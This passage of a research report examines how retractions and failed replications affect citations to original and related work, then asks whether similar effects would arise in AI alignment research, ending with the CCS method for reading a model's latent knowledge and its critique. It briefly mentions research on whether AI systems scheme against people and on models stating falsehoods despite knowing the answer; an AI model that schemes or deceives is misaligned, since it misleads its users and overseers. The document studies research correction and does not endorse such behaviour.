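Rohrer and colleagues also invited psychologists to explain publicly why they no longer trusted one of their own findings. They accepted only cases in which the author took responsibility for the mistake, and received 13 statements. In seven, the authors admitted choosing among analyses or reporting results selectively. Such practices are more embarrassing than a coding error, so the errors that authors admit are not always innocuous.

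The line between self-reported and other errors can be blurred, as one of the statements shows. Ben Jones and Lisa DeBruine had published a study of hormones and make-up preferences along with its data. A colleague who wanted to use the data in a workshop told them that their statistical model was flawed. They checked, agreed within days and asked the journal to retract the article. Lu and colleagues would count this retraction as self-reported, although an outsider found the problem.

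Another statement concerns an error that a study of retractions would miss. Julia Strand had reported that people need less effort to understand speech in noise when they see a circle that pulses with the sound. She later found that her software had delayed the timer whenever the circle was absent. The corrected results showed that the circle increased the effort. Instead of retracting the article, the journal published a new one and linked to it from the old one. If journals often handle honest reports this way, studies of self-reported retractions cover only some self-reported errors, and possibly not typical ones.

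American Scientist's *Retraction Reactions* (2025) considers scientists' fear of retraction rational because about two-thirds of retractions result from misconduct. A reader who knows only that a paper was retracted has reason to suspect its authors. But an author who reports a coding error faces less suspicion than average if the notice explains the error and who reported it. Rohrer and colleagues think the fears may be exaggerated, citing peers' positive reactions to recent admissions, but they write that the effect of self-retraction on reputation is unclear.

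### The study of chatbots and conspiracy theories

In September 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in *Science* that talking to an AI chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by 20% on average. The paper won the Newcomb Cleveland Prize from the journal's publisher in February 2026. In June 2026, *Science* published an expression of concern about the paper, and the case is still unresolved.

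Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* reports that the researchers learned that some of their paper's numbers were hard to reproduce from its public data, investigated, and told the journal what they found. Their analysis had not applied the participant screening rules as the paper described, and an error in merging code had added extra rows to the published dataset. They supplied a corrected analysis and reported that its results matched the original in direction, statistical significance and approximate size.

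Costello told Retraction Watch that none of the conclusions would change (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). The political scientist Brendan Nyhan said he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments, which is stronger evidence for the finding than a reanalysis of the same data. As of early December 2026, *Science* does not appear to have announced the outcome of its evaluation.

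The researchers have continued to work on the subject. In July 2026, they and several co-authors released a revised version of *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), which first appeared in January. The paper reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Chatbots again reduced belief in conspiracy theories when told to argue against them, but could also increase it when told to argue for them. The collaboration began before the expression of concern, so it doesn't show whether such a notice would deter new collaborators.

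It is too early to tell whether the three researchers' other papers will lose citations. If they don't, self-reporting may not be the reason, because the researchers had a prize-winning paper and independent support for its main result, which a junior scientist who reports a similar coding error in an obscure paper would lack. Their report led to a public warning on their paper, which has been in place for about six months even though they supplied a corrected analysis. Other scientists deciding whether to report an error may see that as a penalty.

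## What happens when a result is refuted late, or never retracted?

A retraction can affect other work only if researchers notice it, and most wrong results are never retracted. More often, someone publishes a failed replication, a repeat of the study that does not find the original result. The original paper then loses between 0 and about 14% of its citations, compared with roughly two-thirds after a retraction. Other papers on the topic probably lose very few, but the main studies of failed replications measured citations only to the original papers.

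### Most wrong results get no notice

Journals have retracted about 12 of every 10,000 papers published since 2000. Failed replications are far more common. *The Quantification of Replicability* (2026) describes a project that tried to replicate 274 claims from 54 social and behavioural science journals. The project found a statistically significant result in the original direction for 151 of them (55%).

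A failed replication doesn't prove the original result was wrong, because the repeat may have been too small or differed in some important way. But even if only a tenth of these failures reflect wrong original results, 4.5% of the claims would be wrong, which is nearly 40 times the overall retraction rate.

Journals often publish no warning even after a formal complaint. In 2019, Hugo Studd, Alison Avenell, Andrew Grey and Mark Bolland complained to journals about 172 papers on clinical trials by the Iranian nutrition researcher Zatollah Asemi, alleging unethical conduct, irregular data and results that did not fit the study designs. According to Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don't change citation rates, new study finds*, journals have retracted 23 of the papers, attached expressions of concern to 38, published some other notice on 41 and left 70 without any warning.

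### Two conflicting studies of retracted papers

In a 2026 preprint, the same four researchers report that the notices on Asemi's papers made little difference to citations. This contradicts the 2015 study by Azoulay and colleagues, in which citations to retracted papers fell by 69%, and also a larger study from 2022.

In *Self-correction in science*, Kühberger, Streit and Scherndl (2022) counted citations to 4,159 retracted papers for up to five years before and after retraction, and compared them with 3,240 papers drawn at random from the same journals and years. Citations to the retracted papers fell from 4.85 a year to 1.93, while citations to the controls rose from 3.88 to 4.73. If citations to the retracted papers had grown in proportion to the controls, they would have reached about 5.9 a year, so the retracted papers lost about two-thirds of their expected citations. Kühberger and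 colleagues estimated the loss at about 60%, but that figure does not fully account for the retracted papers' higher initial citation rate and the growth among the controls.

They also compared early retractions, less than two years after publication, with later ones.

| Citations a year | Before retraction | After retraction |
|---|---|---|
| Papers retracted early | 0.62 | 1.53 |
| Their controls | 0.57 | 5.09 |
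| Papers retracted late | 5.46 | 2.15 |
| Their controls | 4.40 | 4.50 |

By the same calculation, early retractions reduce a paper's citations by about 72% and late ones by about 61%. Delay therefore weakens the effect only slightly. It does much more damage by giving other scientists years to cite the paper without warning.

Asemi's papers received their notices an average of five years after publication. Citations to his papers peaked after 45 to 65 months, so a typical notice arrived when interest was about to fall anyway. Studd and colleagues think the trials were already embedded in the literature by then. This may be part of the explanation, but the late retractions in the 2022 study came after a similar delay, and those papers still lost most of their citations. The average delay across all the study's retractions was 3.9 years, so it must have been longer for the late ones.

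The type of notice probably matters more. Fewer than a quarter of the notices on Asemi's papers were retractions, whereas the 2022 study included only retractions. Some of the milder notices were also hard to find. The researchers who wrote the preprint explain in a comment under the Retraction Watch article that two publishers had put many of them only on the articles' own web pages, and that databases did not index them. Anyone who found a trial through a database, or had already saved a copy, would not have seen the warning.

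The choice of controls could also hide an effect. Studd and colleagues compared the papers that had notices with 70 that had none, but the 70 are by the same author and face the same allegations. If readers had become wary of all his work, both groups would have lost citations, and comparing them would not have revealed that loss. But authors' other papers typically lose only about 10% of their citations after a retraction, so this could not easily hide a loss of two-thirds. The researchers also used a set of control articles, which Retraction Watch describes only loosely.

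The preprint covers only 23 retractions, all of them for work by Asemi, so it is weak evidence about retractions in general. Jodi Schneider, who studies the use of retracted papers at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, told Retraction Watch she was not convinced that the result applies more widely. The authors reply that the trials appeared in 65 journals from 25 publishers. That makes it less likely that one publisher's habits explain the result, but Asemi's papers may still be unusual. The 2022 study is a better guide to the effect of an average retraction. The preprint suggests that mild or hidden notices may have no effect.

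Some cases are also far from the average. Kühberger and colleagues mention a paper by Fukuhara and colleagues that *Science* retracted two years after publication. It had 232 citations before the retraction and 1,192 afterwards. The low visibility of the retraction might explain the later citations, but the delay can't. In 2022 the paper's page on the journal's website still did not mark it as retracted, and readers learned of the retraction only if they downloaded the PDF.

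Scientists sometimes keep citing a paper without relying on it. The economist Matt Clancy, in *Does Science Self-Correct?*, describes a study of later citations to 20 retracted papers. Most of the citing authors either seemed to know about the retraction or did not build on the finding. Some, for example, cited the paper only to show that its subject was interesting.

### What failed replications do to citations

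Readers are even more likely to miss a failed replication than a retraction, because nobody labels the original paper. Weinerova, Wallrich and Röseler explain in *Did you know this study was replicated?* that researchers may have to search preprint servers or the supplementary files of more than 20 large projects to find out whether anyone has repeated a study.

*Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) examined 80 papers that three large projects had tried to replicate. The papers came from leading psychology and economics journals and from *Nature* and *Science*. By the end of 2019, the 40 papers that failed to replicate had received an average of 153 more citations than those that replicated.

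This citation gap existed before anyone had repeated the studies, so the failed replications did not cause it. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that referees and editors apply lower standards to results they find interesting. After the replications were published, the gap of 16 citations a year narrowed by only about 1.2, which could easily be chance. Only 12% of the later citations that Serra-Garcia and Gneezy checked acknowledged the failure.

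Specialists who bet on the replications beforehand predicted fairly well which results would fail. The people best placed to react may therefore have already doubted those results and learned little from the failed replications. Most of the later citations may come from people outside that group.

Two other studies used the largest of the three projects, the Reproducibility Project: Psychology. *The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns* (Schafmeister, 2021) found little evidence that 95 replications changed citations to the original studies. *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* (Von Hippel, 2022) examined 98 papers and estimated that a failed replication reduced citations by 5% to 9% relative to a successful one, a difference that was not statistically significant. Because these studies share most of their psychology papers, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement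 between independent samples would be.

They may also have been too small. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, collected 228 psychology papers that had failed to replicate. They found that citations were 14% lower after the failure than they would otherwise have been, and that the decline grew over time. They calculate that their method needs about 100 failed replications to have a good chance of detecting the immediate drop, but Serra-Garcia and Gneezy had only 40.

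However, Clark and colleagues had no control group. They estimated how citations change as a paper ages and looked for a departure from that curve after a failed replication. They acknowledge that psychologists became more critical of older research methods during the same years, and that a general move away from such work would look like an effect of the failed replications. But the decline in approving citations may be larger than 14%, because some later citations are critical.

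Economists appear to react even less. In *Do Negative Replications Affect Citations?*, Coupé and Reed (2022) started with 204 replicated studies, 111 of which had been refuted according to the people who repeated them. They matched these studies with others that had similar numbers of citations each year, not just a similar total. Between 74 and 142 of the studies had close enough matches, depending on how strict the criterion was. Coupé and Reed found no evidence that being refuted reduced a study's citations.

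*Is Economics Self-Correcting?* (Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer, 2025) also found that comments in the *American Economic Review*, a top economics journal, had no effect on citations to the original paper, even when they identified substantial problems. Few people cited the comments at all.

| Study | Field | Original papers | Effect of failure on their citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serra-Garcia and Gneezy | Psychology, economics, general science | 80 | No significant change |
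| Schafmeister | Psychology | 95 | Little evidence of change |
| Von Hippel | Psychology | 98 | −5% to −9%, not significant |
| Clark and colleagues | Psychology | 228 | −14% |
| Coupé and Reed | Economics | 204 before matching | No evidence of a penalty |

A refuted paper could be cited as often as before, but with criticism instead of approval. Hardwicke, Szűcs and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result* by reading 604 articles that cited one of five well-known psychology studies. Groups of laboratories had repeated those studies' experiments with 23 to 211 times as many participants and found practically no effect.

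One of the five studies had reported that people find cartoons funnier when they hold a pen in a way that makes them smile. The favourable share of its citations fell from 88% before the failed replication to 78% afterwards, and the unfavourable share rose from 0% to 7%. For a classic study of ego depletion, the idea that using willpower leaves people with less of it, the favourable share hardly changed, going from 79% to 77%.

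Most authors who cited these two studies did not mention the replication. For the ego depletion study, about 20% mentioned it, and that share did not grow. For the other study, the share rose from 13% to 41% within three years. Among 60 articles that cited both an original study and its replication but sided with the original, only about half gave any reason. These failed replications were famous, so authors probably respond less to ordinary ones. Von Hippel found that fewer than 3% of the articles citing an original study also cited its replication.

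### Did research on social priming shrink?

Social priming may be the best-known case of a whole topic that failed to replicate. It is the idea that subtle cues, such as a picture of a flag or of money, influence people's attitudes and behaviour without their noticing. In 2012, after several failed replications, the Nobel laureate Daniel Kahneman called the topic a "poster child" for doubts about psychological research in an open letter to the psychologist John Bargh.

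The evidence that researchers then abandoned the topic is thin. Clancy cites a news story in *Nature* with anecdotal evidence of a rapid decline, but could find no peer-reviewed study. His article cites nothing later than 2019, so it does not cover more recent research.

The blog post *Psychological Science is Self-Correcting* (2019) counts yearly citations to the work of three psychologists whose findings had failed to replicate. Bargh's citations continued to rise after the letter, began to fall in 2015 and dropped by 200 between 2017 and 2018. Ap Dijksterhuis's citations stopped growing in 2011 and fell by more than 100 in 2018. Fritz Strack's citations rose steeply after 2012, then fell by 150 in 2018. The post uses Susan Fiske, a prominent social psychologist who works on other subjects, as a control, and her citations did not fall.

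Most of these declines rest on a single year, 2018, for which the database was still adding a few citations. Fiske's figures suggest that missing data don't fully explain the declines, but one hand-picked control is weak evidence. The counts also cover everything these people wrote, including work unrelated to priming.

Two of the studies that Hardwicke and colleagues followed were priming experiments, one with flags and one with money. Citations to both stayed about the same after a replication with thousands of participants found no effect. But each had fewer than 60 citations in total, so a moderate decline would have been hard to see.

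None of this shows how many researchers stopped doing priming experiments. To find out, someone would have to count new priming experiments each year and compare the counts with those for similar topics. They would have to count replication attempts separately, because these can increase the number of papers on a topic even as people lose faith in it.

A spillover would be a decline in sound research on neighbouring subjects, such as other unconscious influences on behaviour, and the citation counts do not measure that. If the topic itself did shrink, that would not necessarily be a spillover, because failed replications of several of its main findings had given researchers direct evidence against the work they were leaving.

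### Do the older findings apply to paper mills?

The estimates for related papers predate the mass retractions of 2023. A retraction notice for a paper from a paper mill gives readers a good reason to ignore the paper, but not to stop studying the protein or drug it describes.

The older findings don't settle whether a vague batch notice reduces citations to related papers. Related papers lost no citations after retractions for plagiarism or duplication, but they did when a retraction left the findings in doubt. They could lose citations if readers treat a batch notice as a sign of wider trouble, but nothing should happen if readers never read the retracted paper or the notice.

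Some readers probably miss the notices. In another comment on the Retraction Watch article, a reader describes exporting the references for 47 papers that one Elsevier journal retracted in 2025. The retractions appeared only in an obscure field of the exported data, and the reader's reference manager gave no alert. This is one person's experience, but it shows how someone writing a paper can miss even a clearly labelled retraction.

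*Quantifying the Dynamics of Harm Caused by Retracted Research* appeared in 2025 but follows papers published before 2014, so it can't show how topics fared after the mass retractions. Its estimates are also hard to interpret because the results vary so widely between papers. The median paper that cited retracted work received 11% fewer citations than expected in the second year and 40% fewer in the tenth, based on other papers from the same journals and fields. In the tenth year, the middle half of papers ranged from 100% fewer citations than expected to 41% more.

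The shortfall was larger for papers with only a remote connection to retracted work. In the fourth year it was 19% for papers that cited retracted work directly and 47% for those six citation steps away. A retraction is unlikely to do the most harm to the papers least related to it. If the expected number is an average, a simpler explanation is that a few highly cited papers raise it, so a typical paper falls short even without any link to a retraction.

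A drop in new papers would also be harder to interpret for a topic full of fabricated work. Suppose a topic produces 40 papers a year, 15 of them from paper mills. If journals begin to screen submissions and the mills move elsewhere, output falls 38%, to 25 papers. That fall is larger than the 27% in the 2015 study, even though no honest researcher has left. A useful study would have to exclude fabricated papers from the counts both before and after the retractions.

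Retractions might leave some topics with little evidence. According to a 2025 reader response in The BMJ, groups with many retractions often work in a narrow field, so their papers can have a disproportionate influence on reviews of it. In an extreme case, reviewers checked whether the eligible studies were trustworthy and had to exclude all of them. Any scientists who gave up on such a topic would be responding to a real lack of evidence.

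### When criticism replaces retraction

Spillovers should be much smaller in a field that corrects itself through critiques and failed replications than in the retraction studies. In the 2015 study, related papers lost about a tenth as much as the retracted paper. If the same ratio held for failed replications and the original paper lost 14%, related papers would lose little more than 1%. Even the 2015 study could not have reliably detected an effect that small. Nobody has shown that the ratio holds for failed replications, so this is only a rough guide.

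Retractions are also rare enough to make a topic stand out, but if nearly half of all tested claims fail to replicate, one more failure gives researchers little reason to prefer a neighboring topic.

People also dispute what a failed replication means. Hardwicke and colleagues collected 58 arguments in defence of the original studies, and 45 of them were that differences in method or other conditions might have made the effect disappear. When Ankel-Peters and colleagues surveyed economists who had repeated a study and those who had written the original, the two sides often disagreed about whether the original's contribution still stood. Such disputes may last for years, whereas a retraction usually settles whether others can rely on a paper.

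The greater danger in such a field is that people continue to build on a wrong result, because both it and the sound work related to it keep their readers. Social priming suggests that this can change when many failures accumulate and a prominent person says publicly that the whole topic is in trouble. Criticism then extends to the whole topic, and sound studies within it may lose readers too.

It is unclear whether researchers ignore failed replications or don't know about them. *FLoRA-Notify*, a protocol published in March 2026, describes a randomised trial that could help to answer this. The researchers plan to tell some preprint authors about replications of studies they cite, and compare them with authors who are not told. If the informed authors revise their citations, ignorance was part of the problem, but if they change nothing, better databases and alerts won't be enough.

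The same group is also preparing a larger study of citations, with more than 1,000 replications and matched controls. Weinerova presented preliminary results in May in a talk, *Do Replications Influence the Impact of Original Claims?* (2026), but its published summary gives no figures. The study should give a better idea of whether the 14% decline is real, because it includes far more failed replications than most earlier studies and has the control group that Clark and colleagues lacked.

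## Would the same effects be expected in AI alignment research?

Alignment research would probably not see the same effects to the same degree. Researchers usually correct alignment results through critiques and revised papers. In other fields, even the criticised paper loses few citations after such corrections, so an ordinary error should do little harm to sound work on the same topic. A well-publicised fraud could do more harm than in biomedicine, because alignment topics are young and busy, and a few funders pay for much of the work. Both expectations are inferred from other sciences rather than measured in alignment research.

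### How researchers publish and correct alignment results

Alignment researchers publish mostly on arXiv, a public server for papers that may not have been peer reviewed; on the research pages of AI companies; on forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum; and at machine-learning conferences, mainly NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. The same result often appears in several of these places, and a correction in one is not automatically made in the others.

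Azoulay and colleagues describe two extremes for dealing with false results. Journals could repeat every study before publishing it, or they could publish everything unchecked and leave readers to test what they want to use. Biomedical journals rely on peer review, which falls between the two. Alignment research is closer to the unchecked extreme, because readers often use a result before any referee has seen it.

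An author who finds an error in an arXiv paper can replace or withdraw it. According to arXiv's instructions in *To replace an article*, earlier versions stay public after a replacement, and the daily emails to readers stop listing revisions after the fifth version. A withdrawal is easier to notice. According to *Withdrawing an article*, it creates a new version that shows the reason and has no full text, and readers can still open the earlier versions under a banner that announces the withdrawal.

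Rao, Young and colleagues (2024) collected more than 14,000 papers that authors had withdrawn from arXiv, which held roughly 2.5 million papers at the time. That is about 56 in every 10,000, several times the retraction rate in journals. The two rates are not directly comparable, because an author can withdraw a preprint before any journal has accepted it.

Conferences make it harder to take back a paper. Under ICLR's 2027 rules, authors can withdraw a paper only until the conference announces its decision, and a withdrawn paper stays online with their names on it. A withdrawal is also weak evidence that the paper had an error. ICLR (2026) reports that authors withdrew 5,042 of that year's 19,525 submissions, about a quarter, and many of them probably just expected a rejection.

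ICML tells authors that they cannot withdraw an accepted paper after the deadline for the final version, but can still retract it. Its papers appear in the Proceedings of Machine Learning Research (PMLR). According to PMLR's *Frequently Asked Questions*, anyone with a GitHub account can propose a fix for a typo in the listed title or abstract, but changing the paper itself requires the volume editor's permission.

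NeurIPS (2026) lets authors make minor changes for a short time after the conference. It can also revoke a paper's publication if the authors broke its code of ethics. Separately, NeurIPS's *Academic Integrity in Research Paper Submissions and Reviews* (2024) covers falsified results. It lists sanctions such as suspension and a report to the offender's employer, and allows others, but does not mention retraction. If NeurIPS revoked a paper, readers would have good reason to suspect misconduct. A journal retraction is more ambiguous, since journals also retract papers for honest errors.

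Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose that conferences create a "Refutations and Critiques" track because there is no normal procedure for handling serious errors. They argue that the largest conferences have no editorial board that can remove a flawed paper and no way to attach a correction. NeurIPS can revoke publication, so their claim that nothing can compel authors to withdraw an accepted paper goes slightly too far. But they report that authors rarely withdraw accepted papers even when they admit mistakes, so changing the rules might not be enough.

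Critics therefore turn to blogs, social media, less prominent journals or public comments on the conference's review site. Schaeffer and colleagues mention a critique in the online journal *Distill* that has 2% as many citations as the paper it criticises. In another case, a researcher found that a new training method had beaten the standard one only when the standard one was badly tuned. The researcher described the problem only on Twitter, believing the field would not value a paper about it.

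One of their examples involves a method widely used in alignment research, in which a model writes several answers and keeps the one that scores best on predicted human approval. In 2020, OpenAI researchers published a formula for how far this shifts the model's behaviour. Others later showed that the formula gives only an upper limit, which can be well above the true value. By then, several studies had used the formula to examine what happens when developers optimise a model too hard for predicted approval. Schaeffer and colleagues know of no attempt to check whether the correct calculation would change those studies' results.

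The proposed track would review critiques, link them to the original papers and invite the original authors to respond. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that it could attract hostile or trivial submissions and that critiques can be wrong too. In one case, critics of a defence against adversarial attacks, which use altered inputs to fool a model, had to revise their claims after finding errors in their own experiments. The track's proponents acknowledge that much of their case rests on anecdotes, because there is little research on how the field handles criticism after publication.

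Schaeffer and colleagues published the proposal in the NeurIPS 2025 track for position papers. One of the five categories in the conference's 2026 rules is for negative results, but none is specifically for critiques of published papers. Computational linguistics shows that a conference-based field can have formal corrections. Its online archive, the ACL Anthology, accepts revisions and errata and publishes a short summary of the changes in each revision. The Anthology's guide, *Requesting Corrections*, warns that the archive cannot control how search engines process the changes.

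Company research pages and forums have no common rules for corrections and retractions. A company or an author can usually edit the text at any time, and readers may not be able to see what changed. One advantage of forums over journals is that comments appear directly below the post, so readers of the original can also see the criticism.

### How news of a withdrawal travels

Two recent withdrawals of research about AI show how readers learn of a problem with a paper. One paper is a study in economics and the other is about education, so neither is alignment research.

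*Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (Toner-Rodgers, 2024) reported on the introduction of an AI tool among 1,018 scientists at a large US company. Those who used it supposedly discovered 44% more materials, and patent filings rose by 39%. The paper was only a preprint by an MIT doctoral student, but it became well known. According to Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*, *The Economist*, *The Wall Street Journal*, the European Central Bank and the research service of the US Congress all cited it.

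The economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, whom the paper thanks in a footnote, took their doubts about it to MIT, which reviewed it confidentially. In May 2025, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* that it had no confidence in the origin, reliability or validity of the data. MIT had told the author to ask arXiv to withdraw the paper. When the author did not, MIT made the request itself, although it understood that only authors could do so. arXiv administrators marked the paper as withdrawn four days after the announcement.

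MIT said it acted partly because the paper was so prominent. An obscure preprint with equally doubtful data might never get such a statement.

Privacy law kept MIT from disclosing the outcome of its review, so readers learned that they should not rely on the data but not exactly what was wrong with them. The announcement gave no direct reason to doubt studies of AI and science that used other data, but someone who knew only that a famous paper on the subject had been discredited might still distrust those studies. Nobody seems to have measured whether they lost citations.

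Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan published the education paper in a journal in May 2025. Their meta-analysis pooled the results of 51 earlier studies and concluded that ChatGPT improves students' learning. The journal retracted it on 22 April 2026. By then, readers had opened it 492,000 times and other papers had cited it 270 times, according to GovTech's *Science Journal Retracts Oft-Cited Paper on Positive Impact of ChatGPT* (2026). Plagiarism Today's *Study Claiming AI Helps Students Learn Retracted* (2026) reports more than 500 citations, perhaps from a different database.

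Public criticism had begun about ten months before the retraction. The Finnish researcher Ilkka Tuomi pointed out on LinkedIn that the authors had not assessed the quality of the 51 studies, and that in 33 of them fewer than 35 students had used ChatGPT. The retraction notice mentioned only "discrepancies in the meta-analysis" that undermined the editor's confidence in it.

News of the retraction also spread through social media. Ben Williamson, a researcher at the University of Edinburgh, shared it on Bluesky and LinkedIn, and US media then asked him for comment (University of Edinburgh, *Ben Williamson reflects on Springer Nature retracted paper on ChatGPT in education*, 2026). GovTech quoted him welcoming recognition that "rushed evidence about AI in education was wrong".

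The retraction doesn't support such a broad judgement, because the journal found fault with the meta-analysis and not with the 51 studies. Tuomi's criticism is a better reason for wider doubt, because readers can use it to work out which studies are weak. Someone who saw only the retraction notice might distrust all of them or none.

In both cases, an institution eventually gave a formal verdict. Most disputed alignment results never get one, so researchers have to rely on the kind of informal criticism that came before the retraction of the ChatGPT paper.

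### Which conditions carry over to alignment

The table lists conditions that made the losses in other sciences larger or smaller, and compares each with the situation in alignment research. The last two columns are judgements, not measurements.

| Condition | Evidence from other fields | Alignment research | Expected loss for related work | Strength of inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal notice | Retracted papers lose far more citations than refuted ones | Rare | Smaller | Fairly strong |
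| Honest error or fraud | Related papers lose citations after fraud, with no detectable loss after honest error | Mostly error or exaggeration, as far as anyone knows | Smaller | Moderate |
| Activity and crowding | Losses are concentrated in active and crowded topics | Most topics are young and growing | Larger | Moderate |
| Researchers in companies | Company scientists hardly react | Many work at AI companies | Smaller | Weak |
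| Unresolved doubt | Doubtful findings do as much harm as false ones | Common | Larger | Weak |

The lack of formal notices probably matters most, since researchers can't react to a problem they never hear about. However, alignment is a small field where many people read the same forums, so an informal critique may reach a larger share of the relevant researchers than a failed replication does in psychology.

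Most of the disputed machine-learning papers that Schaeffer and colleagues list involve unfair comparisons, unrealistic assumptions or exaggerated claims, not invented data. If alignment disputes are similar, the effect on related work should be small. But fraud may be harder to detect in alignment research. Outsiders can't repeat an experiment on a model that a company hasn't released, and the US Office of Research Integrity oversees only research funded by public health agencies.

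Honest errors can also do more damage in alignment than the biomedical average suggests. Many papers may use the same benchmark or code, so one bug can affect all of them, much as contaminated cell cultures affected many papers in biology. Related papers would then lose citations for a good reason.

The alignment literature is young, which suggests that losses would be larger. In biomedicine, only papers published in the three years before a retraction lost citations, and a large share of the work on aligning language models is about that recent. Machine learning as a whole is also growing quickly. Schaeffer and colleagues report that submissions to NeurIPS increased tenfold in less than ten years, to more than 27,000 in 2025. Many alignment topics would therefore probably count as active by the biomedical definition, which is based on the share of recent papers.

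But machine-learning papers also go out of date quickly. The citation penalty in biomedicine grew over ten years, and a paper that receives most of its citations within three years has less time to be affected. Its total loss could be smaller even if the yearly percentage loss were higher.

The large number of researchers at companies is weaker evidence that the loss would be small than it seems. Scientists at biomedical companies may worry less about their peers' opinion, but alignment researchers at AI companies publish papers, attend the same conferences as academics and often move between employers, so their reputation in the field matters to them. Their managers can also close a project or move a whole team to another topic more easily than a university can.

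Disputes about alignment results often end without a verdict. If alignment researchers avoid doubtful topics as much as discredited ones, as biomedical researchers did, these disputes would further reduce related research. But the doubtful biomedical papers had all been retracted, and a retraction is a much stronger warning than an argument between two research groups. A long dispute can also attract new papers from people who want to settle it.

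Azoulay and colleagues tested these conditions one at a time, so we can't simply add up their effects. For example, the estimates don't show whether an honest error in a very active topic does any harm.

### Who pays for alignment research

AI companies pay for their own alignment teams, including the computing power. Elsewhere, much of the money comes from a few philanthropic and government funders. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has long been the largest philanthropic funder. In February 2025 it invited proposals for technical safety research and expected to spend about $40 million on them. That July, the UK's AI Security Institute announced a £15 million fund for alignment research, with partners including Anthropic and Amazon Web Services.

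Companies don't usually publish what they spend on alignment, so it is hard to say how concentrated the funding is overall. Biomedicine also has a dominant funder in the NIH, but many panels of outside scientists assess its grant applications. At a philanthropic foundation, a handful of staff may decide whether a whole topic keeps its funding.

Having few funders makes extreme losses more likely without necessarily changing the average loss. Suppose a topic receives $10 million a year, and after a scandal each funder has a 20% chance of leaving, independently of the others. The expected loss is $2 million whether the topic has ten equal funders or one that gives $7 million and three that give $1 million each. But the chance of losing at least $7 million is 20% with the $7 million funder and less than 0.1% with ten equal funders.

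In practice, funders don't decide independently. Smaller ones may follow the largest, and researchers may drop a topic because they expect its main funder to lose interest. This makes a collapse more likely than in the example.

The average loss depends more on what funders know. Someone who understands the research can ask which projects rely on the bad result and continue to fund the others. A funder who mainly wants a problem solved also has less reason to worry about how a topic looks, like the companies in the biomedical study. But a funder whose own reputation depends on a topic may leave quickly after a public fraud, or keep paying for weak work to avoid admitting a mistake.

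Having informed funders should therefore reduce the loss after an honest error, because they can find out which results it affects. It offers less protection after a fraud, when finding out which results are real may take months. There is no direct evidence for either claim.

Data on alignment funding may improve. NeurIPS requires accepted papers to list outside funding their authors received for the work in the three years before submission. But these disclosures may not show what a company spends on its own researchers. Like the NIH figures, they would also omit funding that didn't lead to a paper.

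### What the percentages would mean for one topic

This example is an illustration, not a forecast. It assumes an alignment topic with 60 related papers, about the average in the biomedical study, which would otherwise receive 10 citations each per year, or 600 in total.

| Estimate applied to the topic | Change | Citations lost a year |
|---|---|---|
| Average biomedical retraction | −5.7% | 34 |
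| Retraction in an active topic | −14.4% | 86 |
| Retraction for honest error | No detectable loss | About 0 |
| Failed replication, by rough extrapolation | −1.4% | 8 |

The last row, which reuses the earlier extrapolation from failed replications, is the least certain. But it may be the most relevant, because critics of alignment results usually publish a critique and rarely obtain a retraction. The estimate for honest error is also imprecise, with a 95% range from a loss of 36 citations a year to a gain of about 60.

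A loss of 34 citations would be hard to notice in a single topic. Even if each citation arrived independently, the topic's yearly total would typically vary by about 24, and the difference between the topic and an equally large control group would vary by about 35. Real totals vary more, because a single popular paper can lead to many citations at once. A loss of 86 would be easier to see, but detecting the average biomedical penalty in alignment research would require many comparable cases.

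## What happened to alignment topics after a prominent result was weakened?

In four well-documented cases, researchers mostly responded to the specific weakness critics had found. They tried to repair the method, switched to other methods or reanalysed the data. This looks more like learning than stigma, but the evidence comes mainly from people who stayed in the field and chose to explain themselves.

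None of the four cases involves misconduct. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, published some wrong figures and corrected them. Sparse autoencoders, a tool for examining a model's internal activity, worked less well than their users had hoped. In the other two cases, which concern what a model knows and whether AI systems scheme against people, the observations mostly held up, but critics argued that the conclusions went too far.

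We cannot estimate an average effect from four chosen cases. Even if stigma damaged three in ten topics after such a setback, a random sample of four would miss all the damaged ones about a quarter of the time. Our sample is also not random, because topics that everyone quietly dropped are harder to find, with few posts explaining why people left. Nobody seems to have counted the papers, staff or funding that these four topics gained or lost.

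### Finding what a model knows without labels

A language model can write something false even when its internal activity contains the right answer, for example because it is imitating a common misconception. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), a way to read the answer from that activity without examples that people have labelled true or false. Avoiding these labels matters for alignment because people may be unable to supply them once models contain information that people don't have.

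CCS takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and gives the model two versions, one ending in "Yes" and one ending in "No". It then trains a probe, a simple formula that turns the model's internal activity into a probability that a text is true. For each question, training tries to minimise

[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}²

The left-hand term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The right-hand term is zero only when one of the probabilities is 0, which stops the probe from answering 50% to everything.

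Across ten datasets and five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by first showing them wrongly answered questions. One model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 80%. They called the work an initial step but justified the method with the strong claim that few other features inside a model are likely to be as consistent as truth.

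*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that features other than truth can satisfy the formula just as well. For any yes-no property of a question, such as whether it contains the letter k, a probe could give p(yes) = 1 and p(no) = 0 when the property is present, and the reverse when it is absent. Both terms of the formula are then zero for every question, so a probe that detects the letter k scores as well as one that detects truth.

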